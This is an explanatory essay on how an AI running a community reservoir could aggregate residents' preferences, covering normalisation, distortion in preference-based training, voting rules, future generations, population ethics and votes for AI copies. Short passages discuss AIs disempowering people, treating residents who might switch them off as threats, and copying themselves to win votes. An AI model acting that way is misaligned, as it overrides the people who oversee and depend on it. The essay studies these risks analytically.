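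Variance normalisation is one way to make different people's scores comparable. We subtract each person's average score from all their scores, then rescale the results so that their variance, the average squared distance from zero, is 1. Giving people equal weight then means making their scores equally spread out. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, explains the idea in terms of voting power. If you know very little about what others want, equal variance gives everyone the same chance of changing which option wins.

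Range and variance normalisation both choose Keep from the three reservoir policies, because every resident's scores happen to have the same variance. They disagree in this next case, where the AI must choose one of four repair plans. Forty residents care only about the swimming pool, which plans A and B keep open. The other 60 love plan D, hate plan B, and place A and C in between.

| Plan | Score from each of the 40 | Score from each of the 60 | Total, range | Total, variance |
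|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 40 | −44.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 30 | −40 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 60 | 44.9 |

Range normalisation picks A and variance normalisation picks D. The 40 score every plan either 0 or 1, so their scores are as spread out as they can be. The 60 put two plans in the middle, so their scores vary less, and variance normalisation stretches them by about 41% relative to the 40's scores.

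MacAskill and colleagues argue against range normalisation with the case of Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as the difference between those two extremes is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. The same can happen when comparing people, because a resident who sorts all plans into acceptable and forbidden has their full weight at stake in most decisions, while a neighbour who makes finer distinctions usually has only a fraction of theirs at stake.

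Neither method helps the desperate 49 if the AI normalises each decision separately. When a decision has only two options, both methods give everyone the same gap between the options, so the sum becomes a majority vote. A series of such decisions can leave everybody worse off. Suppose each of three proposals gives two neighbours 1 unit each and takes 3 from the third, with a different neighbour losing each time. Each proposal passes by two to one, and by the end each neighbour has lost 1 unit overall. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that variance normalisation has a similar flaw when someone is unsure which of several moral theories is right. It can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every one of those theories.

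MacAskill and colleagues also prove that any method of this kind can rank A above B, B above C and C above A if it normalises each decision separately. They would instead normalise once, over all the options a person might ever face. A resident who cares mostly about water would then have a lot of weight in decisions about the reservoir and little in others. But somebody has to specify those options and how likely each is to come up. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this would be hard to use because they want a standard for the right decision rather than a practical procedure, but an AI that runs a reservoir needs both.

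Treutlein objects that variance normalisation can leave someone worse off than they would be with no agreement. In one of his examples, the first person can give up 1 unit to save the second person 3, and the second has nothing worthwhile to offer in return. Their utilities have equal variance and equal range, so maximising the sum under either variance or range normalisation requires the first person to make the sacrifice. This is a serious problem for a voluntary deal, because the first person would refuse it. It matters less for a public reservoir, since public policies often require some people to give up a little so that others can gain more.

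### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a well-known objection to adding up utilities without any such limit. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose one resident would get 1,000 units of utility from having the whole reservoir, while the other 99 would get 1 unit each from sharing it. An AI that maximises the total would give the whole reservoir to that resident.

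Normalisation prevents this by limiting each person's influence. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a designer could impose this limit for fairness, even while believing that the monster's preferences are that strong. But the same limit can give an urgent need too little weight. Suppose a resident has dialysis at home, which uses a lot of water, and will die under Spend. If the AI normalises over the three policies alone, her death scores 0, the same as a brown lawn does for the neighbour who most wants a green one.

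Normalising over a much wider set of outcomes would help here. If everyone's scale includes their own death, the neighbour's lawn takes up only a tiny part of his range, while the dialysis patient still has most of hers at stake. The utility monster gains much less from this change, because its influence still can't exceed one person's full range.

### Sacred values

Some people hold values, which Baum calls "protected" or "sacred", that they refuse to trade off against anything else. In his example, one person believes that nobody may ever put excessive pollution into the environment, and another believes that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. An AI that tried to measure these views might find that both are infinitely strong and oppose each other.

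Sacred values don't fit on the utility scale that Harsanyi used. Suppose a resident refuses to accept even the smallest chance of the river below the dam running dry, however large the benefit. Her preferences violate the continuity condition behind that scale, so no finite number can represent how bad a dry river is for her. If we use an infinite number, she overrules everyone whose utilities are finite, and the sum is undefined when two people hold opposite sacred values, because it adds positive and negative infinity.

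A designer can refuse to treat anyone's views as infinitely strong, but Baum objects that this misrepresents people who do hold such views. Replacing infinity with a very large finite number still gives those people almost total control. MacAskill and colleagues describe a moral theory that permits a lie only if it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If we add up values without normalising them, this theory prevails even for someone who is 99.9999% sure that it is wrong.

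Normalisation keeps sacred values from dominating the result, but range normalisation still gives more influence to people who hold them, as it did with Sophie's absolutist theory. A resident who scores every plan that touches the river at 0 and every other plan at 1 has more influence on most choices than one who weighs the details.

Treating each sacred value as a veto respects what people say, but a few conflicting vetoes could rule out every plan, and the veto gives people a reason to call ordinary preferences sacred. The AI could look for evidence that a value is very strong but finite. For example, a resident who calls the river sacred but lets lorries carry chemicals across it already accepts some risk to it.

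### Distortion in AI training

Companies that train chatbots mostly collect comparisons, which don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Researchers use a measure called distortion to describe how much utility can be lost without this information. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility achievable with full knowledge of people's preferences to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method loses nothing, and a distortion of 3 means that people could get only a third of the utility that was possible.

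Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked this out for several training methods. In their model, each person has a utility *u* between 0 and 1 for every reply, and chooses reply *y* over reply *z* with probability σ(β(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))). Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β measures how consistently people choose the reply they prefer. Each person makes one comparison, and there are as many people as the method needs.

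The randomness helps show how strong a preference is. If β is 5, someone with a utility gap of 1 between two replies picks the better one 99.3% of the time, while someone with a gap of 0.1 does so only 62% of the time. But strong preferences still count for too little, because a gap ten times as large puts the chance of picking the better reply only about four times as far above 50%.

For example, suppose 20 out of 100 people give reply A a utility of 1 and every other reply 0, while the remaining 80 give A 0 and every other reply 0.1. With β at 5, A beats each of the other replies in almost exactly 50% of comparisons, and the others tie with one another. The data are therefore nearly the same as if all the replies were equally good, even though A's total utility is 20 and every other reply's is 8. If there are many replies, a method that relies on these data can hardly do better than guess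 which one is A, so it will usually pick a reply with a total utility of 8 instead of 20.

Gölz and colleagues used a population of this kind to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences directly, achieves exactly this. Standard reward learning, which follows the Borda count, always has a higher worst case. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, or twice the best possible, and the proven upper limit is the square of Nash learning's figure:

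| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper limit for reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The losses grow as people choose more consistently, because when people never make mistakes, someone who barely prefers A gives the same answers as someone who desperately wants it.

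These figures for reward learning assume that training can move the model any distance from where it started. In practice, developers limit this drift, and reward learning can then do far worse. In a numerical version of the proof, β is 10, and 2 people in every 10,000 give reply B a utility of 1 and the other replies 0. Everyone else gives C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0. Almost every comparison in the data involves C. B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000 and A beats C only about 2.2 times, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never writes C, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training pushes the model towards B, even though A's average utility is 500 times B's.

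Gölz and colleagues proved that this loss can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's worst case stays the same. They add that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' comparisons, fits its scores the same way reward learning does. Its top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful to the average person than a lower-ranked one.

The results depend on β being the same for everyone. The model treats a person who chooses erratically as one who doesn't care, though they may only be tired or reading too fast. Robbins's point about blood would apply here too, since consistent choices are evidence of consistency and only indirect evidence of satisfaction. The model also assumes that one person's 0.5 equals another's.

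Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured the results on held-out ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. Their method, which can recommend different coffees to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. They proved that their method matches the best possible worst case in every group at once, even when groups overlap. They also proved that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite.

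Serving groups separately can do better than the best single answer. If half of the users want only one reply and half want only another, any single way of answering gives an average utility of at most 0.5, while giving each half its favourite gives 1. A chatbot with user accounts can do this, but a reservoir's operator has to choose one water level for everyone.

### Asking for more than a choice

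The simplest way to learn how strongly people care is to ask them for scores, but they can gain by exaggerating. With honest scores, Keep wins in the reservoir community. Suppose 23 of the 45 residents who favour Spend raise their score for Moderate from 0.1 to 1. Moderate then beats Keep by 53.2 to 52.5, and those residents get a policy that they slightly prefer to Keep. Yet Moderate has the lowest total of the three policies when everyone's true utilities are added up. Range normalisation doesn't prevent this, because the exaggerated scores still run from 0 to 1. Without any limit on scores, people could become utility monsters by reporting larger numbers. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states more generally that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying unless it lets one party dictate the result.

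Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal how strongly people care. Suppose the AI asks each of 100 residents to choose between Spend and Keep, and 50 choose each. They might all be indifferent, or half might desperately want Spend and half Keep. If the AI asks everyone again, about 50 will change their answer if they are all indifferent, but hardly any will if they all care desperately. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference. A designer could then maximise the sum or product of utilities, or any other measure of welfare.

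Inferring how strongly people care from their choices assumes that they choose with some randomness, or that their preferences depend on a few known features of the options. The two questions put to each person should differ, because people remember their answers and repeating a question may reveal little. The AI must also record which answers came from the same person, whereas ordinary reward learning pools everyone's answers. A resident who mildly prefers Spend can still appear to care strongly by choosing it every time.

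Best-of-three questions ask people to pick their favourite of three options. Suppose half the residents rank three policies in the order Spend, Moderate, Keep, and the other half rank them in reverse. The residents then split 50 to 50 on every pair of policies, as they would if they were all indifferent. But if the AI offers all three policies at once, divided residents choose Spend or Keep and never Moderate, while indifferent residents choose each policy about a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that such questions can reveal essentially everything about the distribution of people's utilities. The result requires assumptions about how utilities lead to choices, and people can still exaggerate by always choosing the option they want to help.

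The time someone takes to compare two replies may show how strongly they feel, because people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Measuring response times requires no extra questions, but the AI would have to allow for differences in reading speed, reply length and interruptions, or it would treat slow readers as people who don't care. Paid annotators have little reason to game the measure because the result hardly affects them, but residents, whom it does affect, could answer quickly on purpose once they learned that quick answers count for more.

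Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, discourages exaggeration by charging more for each additional vote. Buying *v* votes costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. If people think every vote has the same small chance of changing the result, they will buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In the case of the 51 and the 49, each of the 49 has 100 times as much at stake and buys 100 times as many votes, so B wins by about 96 to 1.

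If people pay for votes with money, the rich can afford more of them, which brings back the problem of using money to compare how much people care. The usual alternative is to give everyone the same number of credits to spend across many decisions. Rosa might spend 81 of her 100 credits on nine votes about the reservoir and 16 on four votes about the library. For a series of yes-or-no questions, equal budgets have the same effect as variance normalisation over the whole series if people vote in proportion to what they have at stake.

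Exaggerating about the reservoir then leaves Rosa with fewer votes on everything else, but she can still gain by saving her credits for close contests. Groups have a bigger advantage, because one person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten people casting one vote each need only 10 in total. Anyone who can organise friends or open ten accounts can therefore get the same ten votes using a tenth of the credits.

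## Future persons, who cannot vote

Scores, credits and repeated questions can show how strongly people care only if those people are there to answer. Nobody can ask the residents who will depend on the reservoir in a hundred years. The objection on their behalf has three premises:

- The AI's choices affect people who don't exist yet. Suppose the reservoir draws on groundwater that takes centuries to refill, so that years of Spend would leave later residents with much less.
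- Those people have no momentary preferences now.
- The AI's rule counts only the preferences that people have now.

Later residents therefore count only as far as present residents care about them. This is still true if the AI uses idealised preferences but includes only those of people now alive, as coherent extrapolated volition would.

Some people accept all three premises and see nothing wrong with the conclusion. In a 1963 passage that Baum quotes, the economist Stephen Marglin considered it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes a related argument that democratic ideals require a government to discount the future as citizens do in their private decisions. But *Retrieving the Civic Dimension* (2008) points out that any choice of discount rate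 involves assumptions about citizenship and about a political society's place in time. If a community outlasts its members, it may have duties that their votes don't reflect.

A more practical defence is that present people care about their descendants, so an AI that follows their preferences will protect the future indirectly. Baum thinks leaving children out of the count may matter little if their parents have standing. Voting can also reveal concern for descendants that people's behaviour does not show. Rosa may see no point in saving water for her great-grandchildren while her neighbours run their sprinklers, but still vote for a policy that requires everyone to save it.

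This protection is weaker for more distant generations. If people's concern halves with each generation, those ten generations away get about a thousandth of the weight. Concern also tends to follow family lines, so it may miss people whose ancestors haven't moved to the community yet. A filter that drops all preferences about other people would remove this protection entirely. Eckersley warns that AI systems that learn their objectives from existing people could produce a "dictatorship of the present", in which the fate of distant generations never changes the result.

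Marglin's view is easier to accept for an elected government, because each generation becomes the electorate in turn and can reverse much of what the last one did, though no generation can reverse the loss of groundwater that takes centuries to return.

### Proxies for later residents

If later residents are to count in their own right, somebody has to report preferences for them. Baum thinks proxies may be the only way to include them, since no one can survey, observe or scan people who don't exist. He compares a proxy to an associate who votes for someone absent from a meeting, and cites a 1996 proposal by Tonn to give future generations representation in present democracies. But later residents can't choose their proxies or complain to them afterwards, as an absent voter can.

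Because future persons cannot vote, someone else must appoint proxies for them. Proxies elected by present residents may simply repeat those residents' preferences, and if the designer appoints the proxies instead, the designer's ethical views affect the result.

The proxies also need to know whether to report what later residents will prefer or what would be good for them. A proxy who predicts their preferences accurately might not object to Spend, because people who grow up beside a nearly empty reservoir may come to think it normal. Reporting what would be good for later residents makes the proxy a trustee, who has to rely on a view of the good life that those residents might not share.

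The number of votes the proxies hold can decide the outcome. Suppose they all rank Keep first, Moderate second and Spend last. On the original ballots, Keep already beats Spend but loses to Moderate by 70 to 30. Each proxy adds one vote for Keep, so 40 proxies produce a tie between Keep and Moderate, and 41 make Keep the Condorcet winner. Keep also needs 41 proxies to win under the Borda count, but only 16 under plurality and none under instant runoff.

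Equal weight doesn't determine how many proxies there should be. One vote for each future person would leave present residents with almost no influence, since Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. A single proxy would rarely change a result. A fixed share of the vote avoids both extremes, but in this case any share above two-sevenths (about 29%) makes Keep win. A designer who knows the ballots could choose the winner by setting the share.

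Real offices for future generations can avoid this problem by advising without voting. A 2015 Welsh law, for example, created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews how they plan for the long term but can't overrule them. An AI that only counts ballots would ignore such an adviser. A designer could instead let the adviser address residents before they vote, or delay a policy with irreversible effects until residents have voted on it twice.

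### When the choice decides who will exist

The proxies so far represented the same later residents whichever policy the AI chose, but the policy would change who those residents are. A particular person exists only because a particular egg and sperm met, and even a short delay would probably have produced someone else. Water policy affects who moves to a community, who meets whom and when they have children. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made this problem famous, asked how many of us could claim we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

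The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out Parfit's main example. A community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. But the people who live in the worse period would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the choice doesn't seem to have made any of them worse off. Many people believe that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, which philosophers call the person-affecting intuition. Together, these claims imply that the community did nothing wrong by using up the resources, a conclusion Parfit rejected.

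A few philosophers accept that conclusion. Others argue that a choice can harm or wrong people without making them worse off than they would have been. More commonly, philosophers reject the person-affecting intuition and compare how well people would live under each policy, whoever they turn out to be.

An AI that counts preferences has a further difficulty, because its choice determines who has preferences to count. Suppose Spend attracts new building and leads to 200 later residents, while Keep leads to 90 different ones. Suppose also that all of them would have lives worth living, and would rank the policy that brings them into existence first. The result then depends on which of them get proxies:

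| Later residents with proxies | Votes added | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Those who will exist under Spend | 200 for Spend | Spend, with 245 of 300 first places |
| Those who will exist under Keep | 90 for Keep | Keep, which beats Moderate by 120 to 70 and Spend by 145 to 45 |
| Both groups | 200 for Spend, 90 for Keep | Spend, with 245 of 390 first places |

If the AI plans to choose Spend and consults the people who would then exist, they approve, but if it plans to choose Keep, the people who would exist under that policy approve of it too. Consulting both groups avoids this circularity but favours whichever policy creates more people.

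Baum finds the same problem with "posthumans", people so changed by technology that they are a new kind of being. Humanity may prefer to stay as it is, so an AI that counts only humans' preferences might never allow posthumans to exist. An AI that gives posthumans standing in advance would weigh their wish to exist against humanity's preference.

Who is alive to vote today also depends on earlier choices, including atrocities. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to value future generations more than others do, and that many more Indigenous people would be alive today without genocide. A worldwide vote of everyone now alive would therefore probably give the future less weight than it would have if those genocides had not happened. Baum also imagines a country that builds a powerful AI to follow the values of all living humans, after which a rival country kills its population. The AI then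 follows the killers' values. The killings break laws against murder, but they don't violate a rule that simply counts whoever is alive. Governments have also used fertility policies and forced sterilisation to change the make-up of their populations.

### More people or better lives

A designer could tell proxies to ignore who the later residents are and consider only how well they live. The AI would still have to decide how much the number of residents matters. Suppose each of the 200 people under Spend has a utility of 0.3, and each of the 90 under Keep has 0.6. The total is 60 under Spend and 54 under Keep, so Spend is better on the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. Keep is better on the average view, because its average is 0.6 rather than 0.3.

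Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle this because it assumes a fixed group of people. With a fixed group, the zero point of the utility scale doesn't affect the ranking, since subtracting 0.1 from everyone's score lowers every total equally. Here, Spend has more people, so the same subtraction lowers its total by 20 units and Keep's by only 9, and Keep wins by 45 to 40. The total view therefore needs a meaningful zero, usually a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

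Even with such a zero, the total view implies that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 5,500 residents at 0.01 have a total of 55, while the 90 residents at 0.6 have a total of 54.

The average view can be even harder to accept. If the 90 residents already exist, adding 90 more at 0.5 each lowers the average to 0.55. Adding one person who suffers at −1 lowers it only to 0.58. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the person who suffers than to add 90 people with good lives.

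A compromise called critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare, then adds up the results. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius, 1999) gives an example in which that amount is 10. Ten people with a welfare of 5 each contribute 10 × (5 − 10), or −50, while one person with a welfare of −10 contributes −10 − 10, or −20. This view therefore also ranks adding the one person with a bad life above adding the ten people with good lives.

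### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius proved that no way of ranking populations satisfies all five of these conditions:

- Dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if all its members are better off than anyone in the other. A theory that ranks all populations equally breaks this condition.
- Quality: there is some group of people with excellent lives whose addition is at least as good as adding any number of people with barely good lives. The total view breaks it.
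- Inequality aversion: a loss to the best-off people can be made up for by gains to a large enough number of the worst-off, if everyone ends up equal. A theory that looks only at the best-off person breaks it.
- Limited priority: for some number of people, reducing them all from excellent to barely good lives is too high a price for raising one person from a slightly bad life to a barely good one. Maximin breaks it, since it looks only at the worst-off person.
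- Non-sadism: adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad lives. Critical-level utilitarianism breaks it.

The proof compares five communities. The conditions guarantee only that suitable sizes exist, so the numbers here are illustrative:

| Community | Residents |
|---|---|
| A | 100 with excellent lives, 1 with a slightly bad life |
| B | 50 with excellent lives, 51 with barely good lives |
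| C | 1,100 with barely good lives |
| D | 1,100 with lives slightly worse than in C, but still barely good |
| E | 100 with excellent lives, 1,000 with lives slightly worse than in D, but still barely good |

A is at least as good as B by limited priority, because moving from A to B takes excellent lives away from 50 people to help one. B is at least as good as C by quality, because both include 51 barely good lives, and B adds 50 excellent lives while C adds 1,049 barely good ones. C is better than D by dominance. Therefore, A is better than D.

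But inequality aversion implies that D is at least as good as E. Non-sadism implies that E is at least as good as A, since both include 100 excellent lives, and E adds 1,000 good lives while A adds a bad one. D is therefore at least as good as A, which contradicts the previous result.

The theorem does not settle which condition to give up. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and drop the quality condition. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) makes this position harder to defend with a theorem that replaces the quality condition with one meant to rule out a worse result, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the conclusion that a population with excellent lives can be worse than one that combines any number of terrible lives with enough barely good ones. The total view implies both conclusions.

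An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering rejects an assumption behind most of these theorems, that benefits to people who are already well off can make up for other people's suffering. The proofs or the appeal of Arrhenius's theorems also depend on the assumption that a finite number of slight steps leads from a very good life to a very bad one. Someone who thinks excellent lives are better in kind than barely good ones can reject that assumption.

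### Eckersley's uncertain objective

Eckersley argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000), his starting point, proves that any welfare-based ranking that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counter-intuitive consequences. Since people don't agree on which consequence to accept, Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of them into a powerful system. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking.

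Besides leaving some comparisons open, he suggests giving the AI probabilities, such as a 60% chance that Keep is better than Spend. A circle like the one in Arrhenius's proof limits these probabilities. Any complete ranking of communities A to E must violate the conditions on at least one of the five comparisons. The probabilities of a violation on each comparison must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one must be 20% or more. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one probability must be 1/n or more.

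The AI could then choose at random among the options that are sufficiently likely to be best. Or it could take the most likely option if its lead is large enough and otherwise ask for supervision. If the required lead were 30 percentage points, the AI would ask when Keep was 60% likely to be best and Spend 40%.

Eckersley also hopes uncertainty would make AI systems safer. He conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will do so only if others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He hasn't proved either claim, and the exception may cover many cases. For an AI uncertain between the total and average views, controlling the water would be useful under both views, and residents who might switch the AI off would be a threat under both.

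Whether uncertainty escapes the theorems is also debatable. Arrhenius's 1999 proof didn't assume that all populations are comparable. Each condition requires a definite judgment, so an AI that leaves the comparison open fails to meet it. Eckersley regards this as a weaker failure than ranking the two populations the wrong way round. That seems right, but it only makes the problem less serious. *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas, 2016) offers some support for this approach. It describes vagueness about value as a promising way to escape the impossibility theorems or at least soften them.

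The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that moral uncertainty doesn't help if you still end up with a complete and transitive ranking after taking it into account. An AI would end up with such a ranking if it used its probabilities to calculate one expected value for each policy. *Population Ethics under Risk* notes that the traditional conditions don't cover choices with uncertain outcomes, but Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, gives an impossibility theorem for such choices that doesn't assume completeness. In a discussion of that paper, Thornley and the economist Dean Spears agreed that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be satisfactory. If they are right, an AI's ranking could be both complete and satisfactory.

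The proposal also has practical problems when a choice is irreversible. If the AI draws a policy each year with a 40% chance of Spend, the chance of getting through ten years without Spend is only 0.6%. If even one year of Spend does permanent damage, that damage is almost certain. An AI that leaves the water alone has in effect chosen Keep. If it asks for supervision, the people who answer are alive now, so later residents again depend on other people's concern.

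### One vote for each copy

An AI with a vote could copy itself in time to win next month's vote on the reservoir, which nobody could do by having children. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds, the AI systems with the best claim to rights or welfare, as still largely hypothetical. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, agree that no current AI is a person. But they argue that an AI could be a person for political purposes without being able to feel anything, if it had a sense of justice and could form and pursue its own idea of a good life. They think developers may soon be able to build such a system deliberately.

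Denying an AI a vote could then be a serious wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's. She has no say in the rules she lives under, and her makers, who don't want to anger users, forbid her even to express political views. Baum compares excluding AIs merely because they would outvote everyone else to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority.

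But giving each copy a vote would give power to whoever makes the copies. If an AI ranks Keep first, Moderate second and Spend third, 41 copies of it have the same effect as the 41 proxies, and 101 copies have a majority on every question. A company that pays for the hardware and trains the AI's preferences can in effect buy the election. Baum adds that a single cyberattack might change the values of every copy at once.

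It may not be clear how many voters there are. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines an AI that is one individual on Monday, splits into a thousand on Tuesday and merges back into one on Wednesday. On Thursday it splits into a thousand again, and 200 of the copies then lead separate lives. If every copy gets a vote, the AI can gain votes by splitting just before an election. If all the copies share one vote, those 200 have a fifth of a vote between them and can regain their influence only by merging, which might be like dying. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) mentions dormant copies that run only occasionally as another difficulty in counting voters.

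People may also disagree about whether an AI is a person. Schwitzgebel considers giving an AI with a 15% chance of being a person 15% of a vote, but 667 copies would still outvote the 100 residents. The rule would also make the AIs second-class citizens if they are persons, and give power to machines with no interests if they aren't. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza would rather avoid creating AIs whose status is unclear, though Schwitzgebel accepts that this could block valuable technology.

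A simpler answer is to deny AI systems legal personhood. A dozen American states have considered bills to do so since 2022, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for giving digital people rights to own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live under separate ones, as nations do. Separate constitutions wouldn't settle who controls a reservoir that supplies both humans and data centres.

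A designer could also give less weight to voters who closely resemble each other, much as Procaccia and colleagues do with near-identical replies, but this would penalise any large group of humans who agree. Alternatively, each original AI and all its copies could have one fixed share of the vote between them, however many copies there are. That removes the reward for copying, but somebody has to set the share, as with the proxies. A copy that has lived separately for ten years and now disagrees with the other 999 would still have only a thousandth of that share.

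## People whose preferences are inconsistent or change

Every rule so far needs consistent information from each person counted. For the reservoir, that has usually meant one ranking per resident, complete and transitive, which holds for the whole year. Real people can fail to supply such a ranking in four ways:

- Rosa's preferences form a cycle if she prefers Spend to Moderate, Moderate to Keep, and Keep to Spend.
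- They depend on framing if she supports Keep when the ballot mentions the lawns that will survive, and opposes it when the ballot mentions the lawns that will die.
- They reverse over time if, as with her August showers, she wants one thing in advance and another when the time comes.
- They are incomplete if she can't say whether a green lawn is better or worse than a healthy river, and doesn't find them equally good either. If she were merely indifferent, adding a small rebate to the lawn would settle the matter. If her preferences are incomplete, it may not.

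A single poll hides all four, because Rosa ticks a box either way.

### Cycles in one person's choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles in people's preferences. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Participants saw the chances only as the black part of a spinner, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better odds when comparing the first and last, which would create a cycle.

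Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test. The eight who showed signs of this pattern returned for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair of gambles a total of 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. The first participant chose each gamble over the next one in the series 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the last over the first 85% of the time. Another participant described using exactly this method. When asked whether it might lead to cycles, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

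Because Tversky picked participants who were likely to show cycles, his experiment doesn't show how common cycles are, and it may not even show that they happen. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays the places rank A, B, C by distance, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. These choices form a cycle, as with Condorcet's three groups of voters, even though her preferences are not cyclical on any single day.

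Preferences that change in this way can't produce every pattern of choices, however. If someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, both preferences hold at once at least 80% of the time, so a person who is consistent on each occasion must pick A over C at least that often. Tversky's first participant broke a limit like this by only three choices out of 20, which could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested many sets of data from people and animals and found no more violations than chance would produce.

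Genuine cycles may still appear when the options are chosen to produce them. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first, $1, $6 or $8 in the second, and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. The first pays more than the second in five cases out of nine, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. Anyone who picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2016) used lotteries designed on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after allowing for consistent preferences that vary at random.

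For an AI's designer, cycles at a single moment therefore seem to be a smaller problem than preferences that change between occasions. But the professor's example shows that asking more often isn't enough to solve the second problem, since more data would only confirm the cycle.

### The wording of the question

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the classic experiment on framing. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance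 that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although both programmes were the same as those described to the other group.

If the two groups were alike, the change of wording would have made at least half the students switch from the certain option to the gamble. An AI that asked 100 such people could get 72 votes for one programme or 78 for the other, so whoever words the question can decide which programme is chosen.

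Later replications mostly found a smaller effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that a project with 36 research teams found an effect roughly 53% to 67% of the original size. Gaines also asked 1,000 Americans about pandemic rules in the autumn of 2020, and the gap between the two wordings was only about 5 percentage points, too small to be statistically significant. Most other replications during the pandemic did find a clear effect, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that people think harder about a disease they are living through. Gaines also tried a wording that gave both the deaths and the lives saved. It drew more support for the certain option than either of the other wordings, so giving people both descriptions isn't automatically neutral.

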